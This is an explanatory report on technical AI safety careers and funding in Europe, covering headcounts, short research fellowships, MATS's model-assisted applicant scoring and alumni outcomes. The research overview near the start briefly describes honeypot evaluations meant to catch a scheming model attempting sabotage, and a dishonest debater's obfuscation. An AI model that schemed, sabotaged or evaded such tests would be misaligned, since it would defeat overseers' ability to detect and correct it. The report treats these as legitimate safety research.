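# Funding and Careers for Technical AI Safety Researchers in Europe

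## Who counts as a technical AI safety researcher in Europe, and how many are there?

Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is distinct from work on AI law and policy, although the two often share offices and funders. Alignment is the part of this research concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Technical AI safety researchers in Europe work for companies, charities, governments and universities. No register of them exists, and headcounts depend heavily on who did the counting and how they defined the field.

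### What the research looks like

Google DeepMind, the AI company that grew out of a London start-up, has a team that works on severe risks from advanced AI. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe its work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, and three of the team's projects give a fair idea of the range.

The first is in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. The team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. Some of the tools are sparse autoencoders: small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, so that a person can try to label each one. (The tools have partly disappointed. Shah and Farquhar report mostly negative results when the team applied sparse autoencoders to practical tasks, and it moved most of its interpretability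 effort elsewhere.)

Debate is an alignment method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the honest side is easier to defend. A known problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard sub-questions, so that its opponent can tell something is wrong but not where. In the team's partial remedy, prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead assigns a probability to each sub-claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, and its own obfuscation makes that harder.

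A honeypot evaluation resembles a sting operation. Researchers take a real situation in which people have used a model, add an opportunity for sabotage, and watch what the model does. Using real situations makes the model less likely to recognise the test. Shah and Farquhar guess that the method would miss a very competent schemer but might catch an early one.

The field's boundaries are much harder to define than its core. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, wanted to count safety papers, it found no authoritative definition, so it wrote one. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes research directly concerned with making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers explainability, biased training data and the behaviour of image classifiers on corrupted pictures, but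 excludes most work on privacy or public policy.

Many people who call themselves AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say that their team concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does. Others define the field by institution. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added the output of 35 laboratories and some individual authors to an existing collection of safety papers. A doctoral student in Munich who studies why medical image classifiers fail on scans from a new hospital is a safety researcher by ETO's definition, but probably not by either of the others.

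### Employers, and what they hand out

The companies include the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind lists jobs in London, Paris and Zurich. Non-profit laboratories are usually much smaller and rely largely on donations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and is the largest research employer among government bodies. In universities, a principal investigator leads each research group and holds its grants.

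Many newcomers reach these employers through a fellowship, a fixed period of paid research or training, usually three to six months in this field. An established researcher, called a mentor, sets or supervises the fellow's project.

Four kinds of support recur, and they are easy to confuse because a single announcement may mention several:

- A salary comes with an employment contract, and so normally with sick pay, pension contributions and some protection against dismissal.
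- A stipend is a living allowance for a fellow or student. It can match a salary in cash and still carry few or none of those rights.
- A grant is money for a stated purpose, and it often goes to an organisation. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended £1,268,000 for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a charity that runs a shared research centre. No researcher receives such a grant as pay unless the charity turns part of it into salaries or stipends.
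- A compute allocation is a right to use processing power. Providers measure it in GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) or node-hours (one server for one hour), so an hour on a server with eight processors is one node-hour and eight GPU-hours. Companies also give API credits, which are prepaid use of a model over the internet without access to its internal parameters.

A stipend buys very little computing and a compute allocation doesn't cover living costs, so a doctoral student may well live on a stipend from one source, run experiments on an allocation from a second and travel to conferences on a supervisor's grant from a third.

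### What "Europe" means for a researcher

For research funding, Europe extends beyond the European Union. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, is open to the 27 member states and to "associated" countries, which pay into the programme so that their researchers can compete on roughly the same terms. The United Kingdom has been associated since January 2024. Switzerland signed its agreement in November 2025, retroactive to the start of that year. Norway, Iceland, Serbia, Turkey and Ukraine are also associated, as are a few countries far outside Europe, such as Canada, which has access to only part of the programme. Horizon Europe includes the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers in any field on scientific merit. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers and allot time on them, has a separate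 membership.

The labour market has different borders. EU citizens can work in any EU country, and agreements extend much the same freedom to Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. The UK left the free movement system at the end of 2020, so a French researcher in Paris can join a British team on an EU-funded project but needs a visa to take a job with that team in London. The visa requirement matters more in AI safety than in most sciences because so many of the specialised employers are in London.

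### How the field began in Europe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic centres to study risks from advanced AI, at the University of Oxford in 2005. The university closed it in April 2024. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, dates UK concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012 and links it to progress at companies like DeepMind, although regulatory discussion at the time was about bias and discrimination.

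AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme in which small teams work on a research problem together, gave newcomers a route into the field when it held its first edition on Gran Canaria in 2018. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and soon housed several training programmes and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. That November, the British government turned a taskforce with £100 million in funding into what is now AISI. The EU and France joined the UK as founding members of an international network of such institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up its own, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

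### The worldwide count

The figures people in the field usually repeat come from one analyst's spreadsheet. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, put the technical field at about 300 full-time equivalents worldwide (two people working half-time count as one). In September 2025, the same analyst raised the estimate to about 600 technical staff, with another 500 people in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy, as recorded in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

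The analyst searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and listed 70 technical ones. He estimated the number of people at each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications, and described each estimate as an intuitive guess. He then plotted the totals from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve, which gave growth of 21% a year in people and 24% a year in organisations. At 21% a year, the number of people doubles in a little over three and a half years.

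That growth rate is less reliable than the total. Going from 300 people to 600 in three years would take growth of 26% a year, not 21%, and the two figures differ because they are based on different data. The 2025 list includes older organisations that were missing from the 2022 list. Adding up its entries for organisations that already existed in 2022 gives between 365 and 400 people for that year, so part of the apparent doubling comes from counting more organisations. However, the analyst also gave every organisation its present size from the day it was founded, which inflates the early years and understates growth. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up, but its safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*.

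Readers of the 2025 analysis mostly thought the total was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, pointed out that the list counts people employed at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety, so it misses academics who work almost entirely on safety but do not use the label. It listed 10 people at his centre, where he counted 18. He also noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. A third noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that if the pattern held, the real total was 50 to 100% higher, which would put it between 900 and 1,200. The list also overcounts somewhat, because Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, appears twice and not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research, but the omissions are probably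 much larger.

The analyst suspects that academic safety work has grown faster than the new organisations. Publication data are consistent with this. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies 0.3% of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences as safety research in 2019, and 8.3% in 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the whole field, but there is a rough one for four companies from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her tally as about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 spreadsheet lists 85 people at the first three companies, and xAI's safety team reportedly had only two or three. Six months of hiring cannot plausibly explain this fourfold gap. More likely,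 Olson included jobs that the spreadsheet left out, such as moderating chatbot use, but her column's definition of a safety role is unclear.

### A floor for Europe

None of these counts has a breakdown by country. The closest substitute is the count of papers in ETO's *AI safety*, which lists 2,588 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a German organisation, 2,471 with one in the UK, 1,159 in France and 1,047 in Italy, against 11,829 in the United States. Among the most-cited articles, the UK has 313 and Germany has 264. The national figures cannot be added together, because an article with authors in Munich and Oxford counts once for each country. ETO defines safety broadly enough that Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten firms in the world with the most safety articles.

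A minimum headcount has to come from figures for individual employers. The table uses the 2025 spreadsheet's figures for a few organisations clearly based mainly in Europe, plus half its figure for Google DeepMind.

| Employer | Main European base | Technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | London | 50 |
| Apollo Research | London | 19 |
| Google DeepMind (half of 30) | London | 15 |
| Conjecture | London | 10 |
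| GoodAI | Prague | 5 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | Prague | 5 |
| Total | | 104 |

The halving is a guess, because no published figure divides the team between San Francisco and London. Farquhar and Shah write that most people on their team will be most productive in one of those two cities. Thirty is the low end of the range of 30 to 50 that a team member gave in 2024 for all locations. That range excludes colleagues who work on the safety of present-day products. The AISI figure is also conservative, since European Business Review put the institute's total staff at over 150 in early 2025.

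About 100 full-time researchers is therefore a reasonable minimum for 2025, and the true number is probably a good deal higher. The table omits staff at the European offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for AI models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that more than 40 people work in the office's safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, but their main job is supervising companies rather than doing research.

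The 2025 spreadsheet's biggest gap is in its coverage of universities. Nearly all the academic groups it lists are American. It includes Cambridge but not ETH Zurich or the Technical University of Munich, which ranks ninth in the world in ETO's table of safety publications, with 340 articles.

Europe's share of safety papers offers another way to estimate the number. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found European-affiliated authors on 18% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Applying that share to worldwide headcounts of 600 and 1,200 gives 108 and 216 people in Europe. This is a weak check because the share uses a broad definition of the field and the headcounts use a narrow one, but it suggests that the narrow field in Europe numbers in the low hundreds rather than the thousands.

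The choice of definition also affects where the field appears to be concentrated. Nine-tenths of the people in the table work for employers based in London, but Germany is slightly ahead of the whole UK in ETO's count of papers. These figures are compatible because London has most of the organisations that exist specifically to work on AI safety, while much of the research on the continent takes place in ordinary university departments, under other names and on general science budgets.

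## How do short research fellowships work, and who gets in?

Four independent programmes run research fellowships of two or three months in Britain: MATS (which has offices in Berkeley and London), LASR Labs and Pivotal (both in London), and ERA (in Cambridge). ARENA, also in London, is a training course in the engineering skills that such projects need. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. An unusually detailed analysis of how MATS chose between them is public.

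### What the programmes offer

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the largest of the four and runs three cohorts a year. It groups its projects into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. In some streams, the mentor assigns the topic. In the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the Californian non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences.

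Most MATS fellows have worked from Berkeley. Those in London have mainly been people who have a mentor there or prefer to live in the UK. For summer 2026, MATS arranged visas only for the United States, so a French applicant with no right to work in the UK could get help moving to California but not to London.

At LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), fellows work in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic paper. Fellows spend an introductory week studying and criticising several possible projects, and LASR then forms teams according to their preferences. Each team has 12 weeks to finish and submit its paper, with a supervisor from an organisation such as AISI, Google DeepMind or Apollo Research. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview. LASR supports visa applications under a British temporary exchange scheme, which makes it more accessible to people from the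 EU than MATS's London office.

Pivotal and ERA both pair fellows with mentors. Since 2025, Pivotal has had people apply to named mentors so that projects have a clear scope from the start. Each Pivotal cohort has about 25 fellows, who have weekly meetings with both their mentor and a research manager. ERA instead chooses its fellows before finding them mentors, so applicants don't know whom they will work with, according to its *About the Fellowship*. *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice reposted by Mansoura University in Egypt, describes a written application that takes about two hours, an interview for roughly the top 20%, and a second interview of 15 minutes.

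| Programme | Latest round | What fellows do | Stipend | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, January–April 2027 | Project with one or more mentors | $6,400 a month, plus housing | 6–12 months at $7,680 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, January–April 2027 | Paper by a team of 3–4 | £15,000 | Some teams continue with their supervisor |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, June–August 2026 | Project with one mentor | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Up to 6 months |
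| ERA | 10 weeks, January–March 2027 | Project with one mentor | £10,000 | 6 months or more |

Stipends have been rising. LASR Labs' winter 2027 stipend is 36% higher than the £11,000 it offered for its summer 2026 round, which was also 13 weeks long. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, before raising its stipend to $6,400.

LASR pays about £1,150 a week and ERA £1,000, and their fellows have to cover housing out of this. Pivotal pays £670 or £890 a week, and also gives £2,000 towards housing to fellows who don't already live in London. MATS pays $1,600 a week and also provides accommodation in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. All four cover travel and at least some meals.

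For winter 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute, which would come to about $48,000 over the programme. Elsewhere, MATS advertises $24,000 for the same cohort, which matches the lower cap of $8,000 a month for non-technical projects. Pivotal's compute support has been much smaller, at £2,500 or more per fellow in one recent round.

Few research projects are finished in nine or even twelve weeks, so extensions matter. More than 80% of MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, and they can spend it in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. Harvard career services reported a rate of 70% for a recent Pivotal cohort. ERA offers extensions only to its top fellows, as full-time funded posts called Research Scholars. MATS is also launching a separate Residency, and applications for the second intake open in March 2027.

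ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) suits people who can program but cannot yet run machine-learning experiments on their own. Its recent cohorts have spent about five weeks working through exercises, mostly in pairs. Participants build a small language model, study how it works internally, train systems with reinforcement learning and write tests for dangerous capabilities. They finish with a short project of their own. ARENA has normally covered travel, accommodation and meals. The teaching materials are free online, so people who don't get a place can still work through them.

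### The shared office and the donors

LASR, Pivotal and ARENA are all based at LISA, the shared research centre in London. LISA provides desks, meals and meeting rooms, so a programme with 25 fellows doesn't need to lease and run an office for a few months a year. Fellows also work in the same building as possible employers and supervisors. For example, a researcher from Apollo Research has supervised LASR teams. LISA also houses organisations further from technical research, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI.

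Fellows pay nothing, and at least part of the programmes' funding comes from philanthropy. MATS is a public charity in the United States. Open Philanthropy recommended £230,010 for LASR's fellowship, on top of its much larger grant for LISA. At the current stipend rate, the LASR grant would cover 15 stipends and leave almost nothing for staff, food or flights. Because the same donor has funded both LASR and the building it uses, a change in that donor's priorities could affect both.

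### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The details of MATS's procedure come from an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026, which MATS (2026) almost certainly produced to plan its next round. The site draws on application records from five cohorts and on mentors' confidential ratings of fellows, which outsiders would not have. One part of it, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits someone called Sanyu with re-running some of the scoring, and MATS's staff page for Sanyu Rajakumar describes him as the manager who runs its application process. (MATS numbers its cohorts, and 10.0 is summer 2026.)

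The analyst also seems to have used an AI assistant, since the notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file where users of Anthropic's coding tool keep their instructions. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable. For example, the commentary gives a 60 to 70% chance that a mentor wanted an applicant who scored in the top tenth, but the table for the top fifth implies that the chance was at most 57%.

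Until then, streams had reviewed their own applicants, with some central scoring in the preceding round. That became harder as the number of applicants grew. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. MATS therefore moved most of the early reviewing to a central process that relied on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

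Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as policy or theory. About three-quarters chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. In the first stage of selection, a language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also wrote a recommendation for each possible pairing of applicant and stream, from "strong reject" to "strong advance", which mentors could consult later.

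A language model then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a single score between 0 and 4, using a formula given in *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*:

Score = 0.50 × (Research Skills × relevance) + 0.35 × Technical Execution + 0.15 × Soft Skills

Technical Execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

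The relevance multiplier applies only to Research Skills and depends on how well an applicant's experience fits the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

Suppose that Lena, an invented doctoral student in Munich, works on medical image classifiers. She gets 3 for Research Skills, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for Soft Skills. Her Technical Execution grade is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.0. Technical Execution therefore adds 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.05 to her score and Soft Skills adds 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, whichever streams she chooses. Only the contribution from Research Skills changes:

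| Relevance of Lena's experience | Research Skills contribution | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (1.0) | 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 = 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Adjacent (0.85) | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275 | 2.775 |
| Distant (0.60) | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 = 0.90 | 2.40 |

If the model rated Lena's research as distant, full marks in every other category would bring her only to 2.90, below the 3.00 she would get with direct experience and ordinary marks elsewhere. MATS has not published a cut-off, but *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.68 if they had taken an optional test of research judgement and 2.25 if they had not. A score of 3.00 would put Lena well above both averages, and 2.40 would put her between them.

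MATS sent about 600 applicants to the mentors based on their scores. These applicants applied to individual streams, and mentors read their applications, gave some of them interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS then made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

The figure of 600 understates how many people the mentors saw. The site's data contain 791 empirical applicants at this stage, and 1,059 across all tracks. This is partly because MATS let some lower-scoring applicants through by other routes, which *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes. These applicants included 118 people added as a top-up and 14 who had done well on a coding test.

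The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda ran a separate selection process for his stream. MATS invited about 32 people to a five-week online trial in February and March 2026 and planned to keep about eight for the summer (MATS, 2025). Eight of the 14 trainees who had failed MATS's central scoring still made a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's process. The group is very small, but this suggests that watching people do research for several weeks can identify candidates whom a scored application misses.

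### The case for scoring

The simplest argument for a rough filter is that it saves mentors time. MATS had about 100 mentors for summer 2026, most of them with full-time research jobs, and without one there would have been hundreds of applications to review for each popular stream. A rough filter is useful if it rarely rejects someone the mentors would have wanted.

By that standard the score did fairly well. Among empirical applicants, mentors ranked 29% of those with scores in the top fifth, 8% of those in the next fifth and about 2% of the rest. Some of this difference is automatic, because mentors could not rank people they never saw. A fairer test uses only the applicants who reached mentors. In that group, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

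MATS had set the weights by judgement, and *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to the mentors' actual choices. The fitted weights gave Research Skills 57% of the total instead of 50%, raised mathematics from 7% to 23% and cut machine-learning engineering, Lena's strongest subject, from 17.5% to zero. But they improved the success rate in that kind of comparison only from 67% to 71%, on a sample of just 65 ranked applicants. The relevance multipliers were already close to the best-fitting values. So the exact weights probably don't matter much, although Lena might reasonably wonder why the formula gave engineering so much more weight than the mentors appeared to.

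*How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream. The language model recommended rejection in 803 of them, and mentors ranked the applicant in only six of those. This is limited evidence that the model judged applicants well, because it recommended 91% of all pairings and so had little opportunity to miss anyone. Mentors could also see its advice, which may have influenced their rankings. Everyone in the sample had already passed the automated screen, so the figures don't show how many good applicants the screen rejected.

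Central scoring did not obviously change the balance between men and women. According to *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women succeeded in summer 2026, compared with 9.3% and 10.2% in the previous cohort. The 2026 data include only 30 successful women, so a moderate change in either direction could easily be due to chance.

### The case against

All of this evidence concerns whether mentors wanted an applicant, which may not predict whether the applicant then did good research. MATS had learned this from its coding test. In three earlier cohorts, people with higher scores on a standard test from the company CodeSignal were clearly more likely to get in. Among those admitted, though, scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated their work. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02,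 where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

That finding is a little weaker than it looks, because fellows with poor coding scores presumably had other strengths that got them into MATS, and those strengths would hide any benefit of coding skill. The test might still predict performance well across all applicants, but MATS cannot check because it has no ratings for people it turned down.

The rest of the application was not much more informative. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, test results and reviewers' grades together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, since each comes from fewer than 70 fellows and the analyst tested the predictions on the same people used to make them. Much of a fellow's success may depend on things an application can't show, such as whether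 they get on with their mentor and whether the project is feasible.

The new score has had only one outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers set a five-hour engineering exercise for applicants to the megastream, and 87 people completed it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of just 0.05 between their MATS scores and their exercise results. All 87 had already done well in selection, which makes any correlation harder to detect, so the result casts doubt on the score but doesn't disprove it. As of May 2026, mentors had not yet rated the summer fellows.

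Human graders may also do better than the model. The analyst applied a simplified version of the automated grading to fellows from two earlier cohorts. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while the grades human reviewers had given at the time accounted for about 17%. The full system uses much more of the application, so it may predict the ratings better, but nobody had yet tested it in the same way.

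The process may also favour people who already belong to the field. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those without one, according to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Having such a referee may simply reflect relevant experience. But such experience is easier to get in London or Berkeley than in most European university towns, and the relevance multiplier also rewards it.

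MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and graded how closely their answers matched a reference order. In *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth closest to the reference and 3.8% in the fifth furthest from it. The analyst recommends keeping the question as a low-effort screen. It may well identify people who have read and thought about the subject, but it would also penalise applicants who know the arguments and disagree with MATS about them, and a young research field has reason to want a few such people.

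MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of their application unless a particular test allows it. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. On the question with the most answers, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose text was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose text was classified as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the analyst notes a particular risk for non-native English speakers who use AI only to correct their writing. That describes a large share of potential applicants from continental Europe.

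On balance, the evidence supports using the score to set aside the weakest applications, as the analyst recommends, but gives little reason to trust small differences between strong candidates. Mentors in interpretability favoured mathematics and research experience, while those working on ways to monitor and restrain untrustworthy models favoured software engineering and soft skills, so a single formula would not suit both streams well. A better formula is also unlikely to improve MATS cohorts much, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts even though the selection process changed.

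MATS revised its selection procedure for winter 2027, adding a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical applicants who passed the first stage took one or two standard assessments of research judgement and technical skill before choosing streams. MATS kept a coding assessment of three to five hours, although the May analysis had recommended giving the CodeSignal test less weight or dropping it. Mentors and applicants now rank each other, and a matching procedure uses both rankings to decide offers. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026. Rejected applicants can reapply, and MATS regularly accepts people who have applied several times.

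## Where do fellows go afterwards, and what does that prove?

Most people who complete the main fellowships seem to stay in AI safety. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni do, LASR Labs claims 90%, and an outside count covering nine fellowships found about 80%. These figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. Finding that out would require comparing fellows with similar people who did not take part. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, ERA and ARENA, and found that none had published such a comparison.

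### What the programmes report

While recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS gave "about 80%" for alumni in general. MATS now has 631 alumni and puts the figure at 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The drop could mean that recent graduates have had a harder time finding work, or only that they have had less time to look.

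Figures for fellows "working in AI safety" can include people without a job in the field, such as independent researchers and PhD students. MATS followed up a small group of fellows who had taken an extension in spring 2024, and reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That total seems to consist of 33% of the group doing independent research, 22% studying for a PhD and only 6% at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found employment. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. The job market has changed a great deal since 2024, but newer figures may well use the same broad definition.

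According to LASR Labs, 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", at employers such as AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI. That wording would include someone who took a safety job and left after six months. The employers also include Coefficient Giving, so not all the jobs are in research. LASR doesn't say how many alumni the percentage covers, and Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts.

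Pivotal Research lists places where some of its 129 alumni have gone, including AISI, Google DeepMind and doctoral programmes at Oxford and at EPFL in Switzerland, but it gives no percentage.

ARENA, the engineering course, publishes much more. It surveyed all 26 people who finished its course in June 2026. Six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA notes that all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in a hiring process, and two of those credited ARENA or its location at LISA. Of the other 14, eight were still applying, five planned to apply and one did not plan to work in AI safety. Of the 29 participants ARENA surveyed in the previous cohort, one credited the course with getting them into a hiring process.

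ARENA calls the two cases from June "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had a job yet. But the last day of a five-week course is too early to judge anyone's career, and ARENA mainly aims to teach. It has better evidence for its teaching. Participants' ratings of their own skill rose over the course from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for evaluating language models, and from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with ARENA's four weeks of teaching. These are self-assessments rather than test results, but everyone who finished the course answered.

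### What MATS alumni said in 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go*, part of the same website that analyses MATS's admissions, breaks down 106 of them by cohort. (Numbers ending in .1 appear to be extensions.)

| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
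|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% |

The last column is almost certainly wrong. It implies that 86 of the 106 respondents, or 81%, worked at frontier labs, and MATS would surely advertise such a result. The analyst probably miscategorised employers. That also casts some doubt on the column beside it, which adds up to 95% at AI safety organisations, while the commentary on the same page gives a range of 50% to "80%+". The publication figures are easier to believe, since they are lower for the eighth cohort, whose members had had little time to publish.

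The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Respondents named increased research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times and individual support from staff 13 times. The commentary concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Skill was the most common single answer, but résumés, connections and references together account for 75 of the 126 mentions.

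A fellowship adds to what the field can do if it makes someone a better researcher. If it only improves their résumé, it may just change which of two equally good candidates gets a job. Some readers of Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that even this can help employers with little time for recruitment, because the programme has already screened the applicants.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal. The dataset also includes policy and journalism programmes, so it doesn't describe technical researchers alone.

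Clay found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. Among ERA's fellows, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows, who were more likely to have done one already. Many people seem to do ERA on the way to another fellowship, while MATS is more often the last one they do. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows needed another fellowship afterwards. One reader compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate, which seems fair for programmes that last only about three months.

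Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work, and describes it as directional.

Some people in the field worry that fellowships train engineers who then help companies build more powerful AI. When a reader asked about this, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. He didn't give their roles, so some may be improving models, but others could be working on security or policy. This is the best estimate available, but it is as rough as the 80% figure.

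### How much the missing people could matter

Surveys and profile searches both miss people, probably not at random. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to answer a survey from MATS or to keep a safety fellowship listed on LinkedIn. A survey has response bias when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

A calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let r be the share of alumni whose outcome is known, and p the share of that group who work in AI safety. The true share of all alumni working in the field is then between r × p, if none of the missing alumni do, and r × p + (1 − r), if all of them do.

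MATS's earlier alumni survey, published in 2024, had a response rate of 46%. Suppose 80% of respondents to a survey like this work in AI safety. Out of 100 alumni, 46 would answer, and about 37 of them would be in the field. The 54 who didn't answer could all have left or all have stayed, so the true share would lie between 37% and 91%.

The 123 respondents to the 2025 survey were about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS had around that time. Clay estimates that his profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni.

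| Data | Share with a known outcome | Of those, in AI safety | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with MATS's earlier response rate | 46% | 80% (assumed) | 37–91% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 28% | 95% | 26–99% |
| Clay, if he found half of alumni | 50% | 80% | 40–90% |
| Clay, if he found a third | 33% | 80% | 27–93% |

The true shares are very unlikely to be at either end of these ranges. If the missing people were half as likely as the others to work in AI safety, which the data don't rule out, the true share in the first row would be 58%. The summary of the selection analysis for MATS recommends treating the 2025 survey as an upper bound, which seems right.

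Programmes could largely avoid this problem, because they know the name of everyone they have admitted. For its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the training organisation BlueDot Impact looked online for signs of safety work by each of the 342 people it had offered a place. It also recorded that only 18 of them (5%) had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, a baseline that most of the fellowship figures lack.

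### Why even a true 80% would prove little

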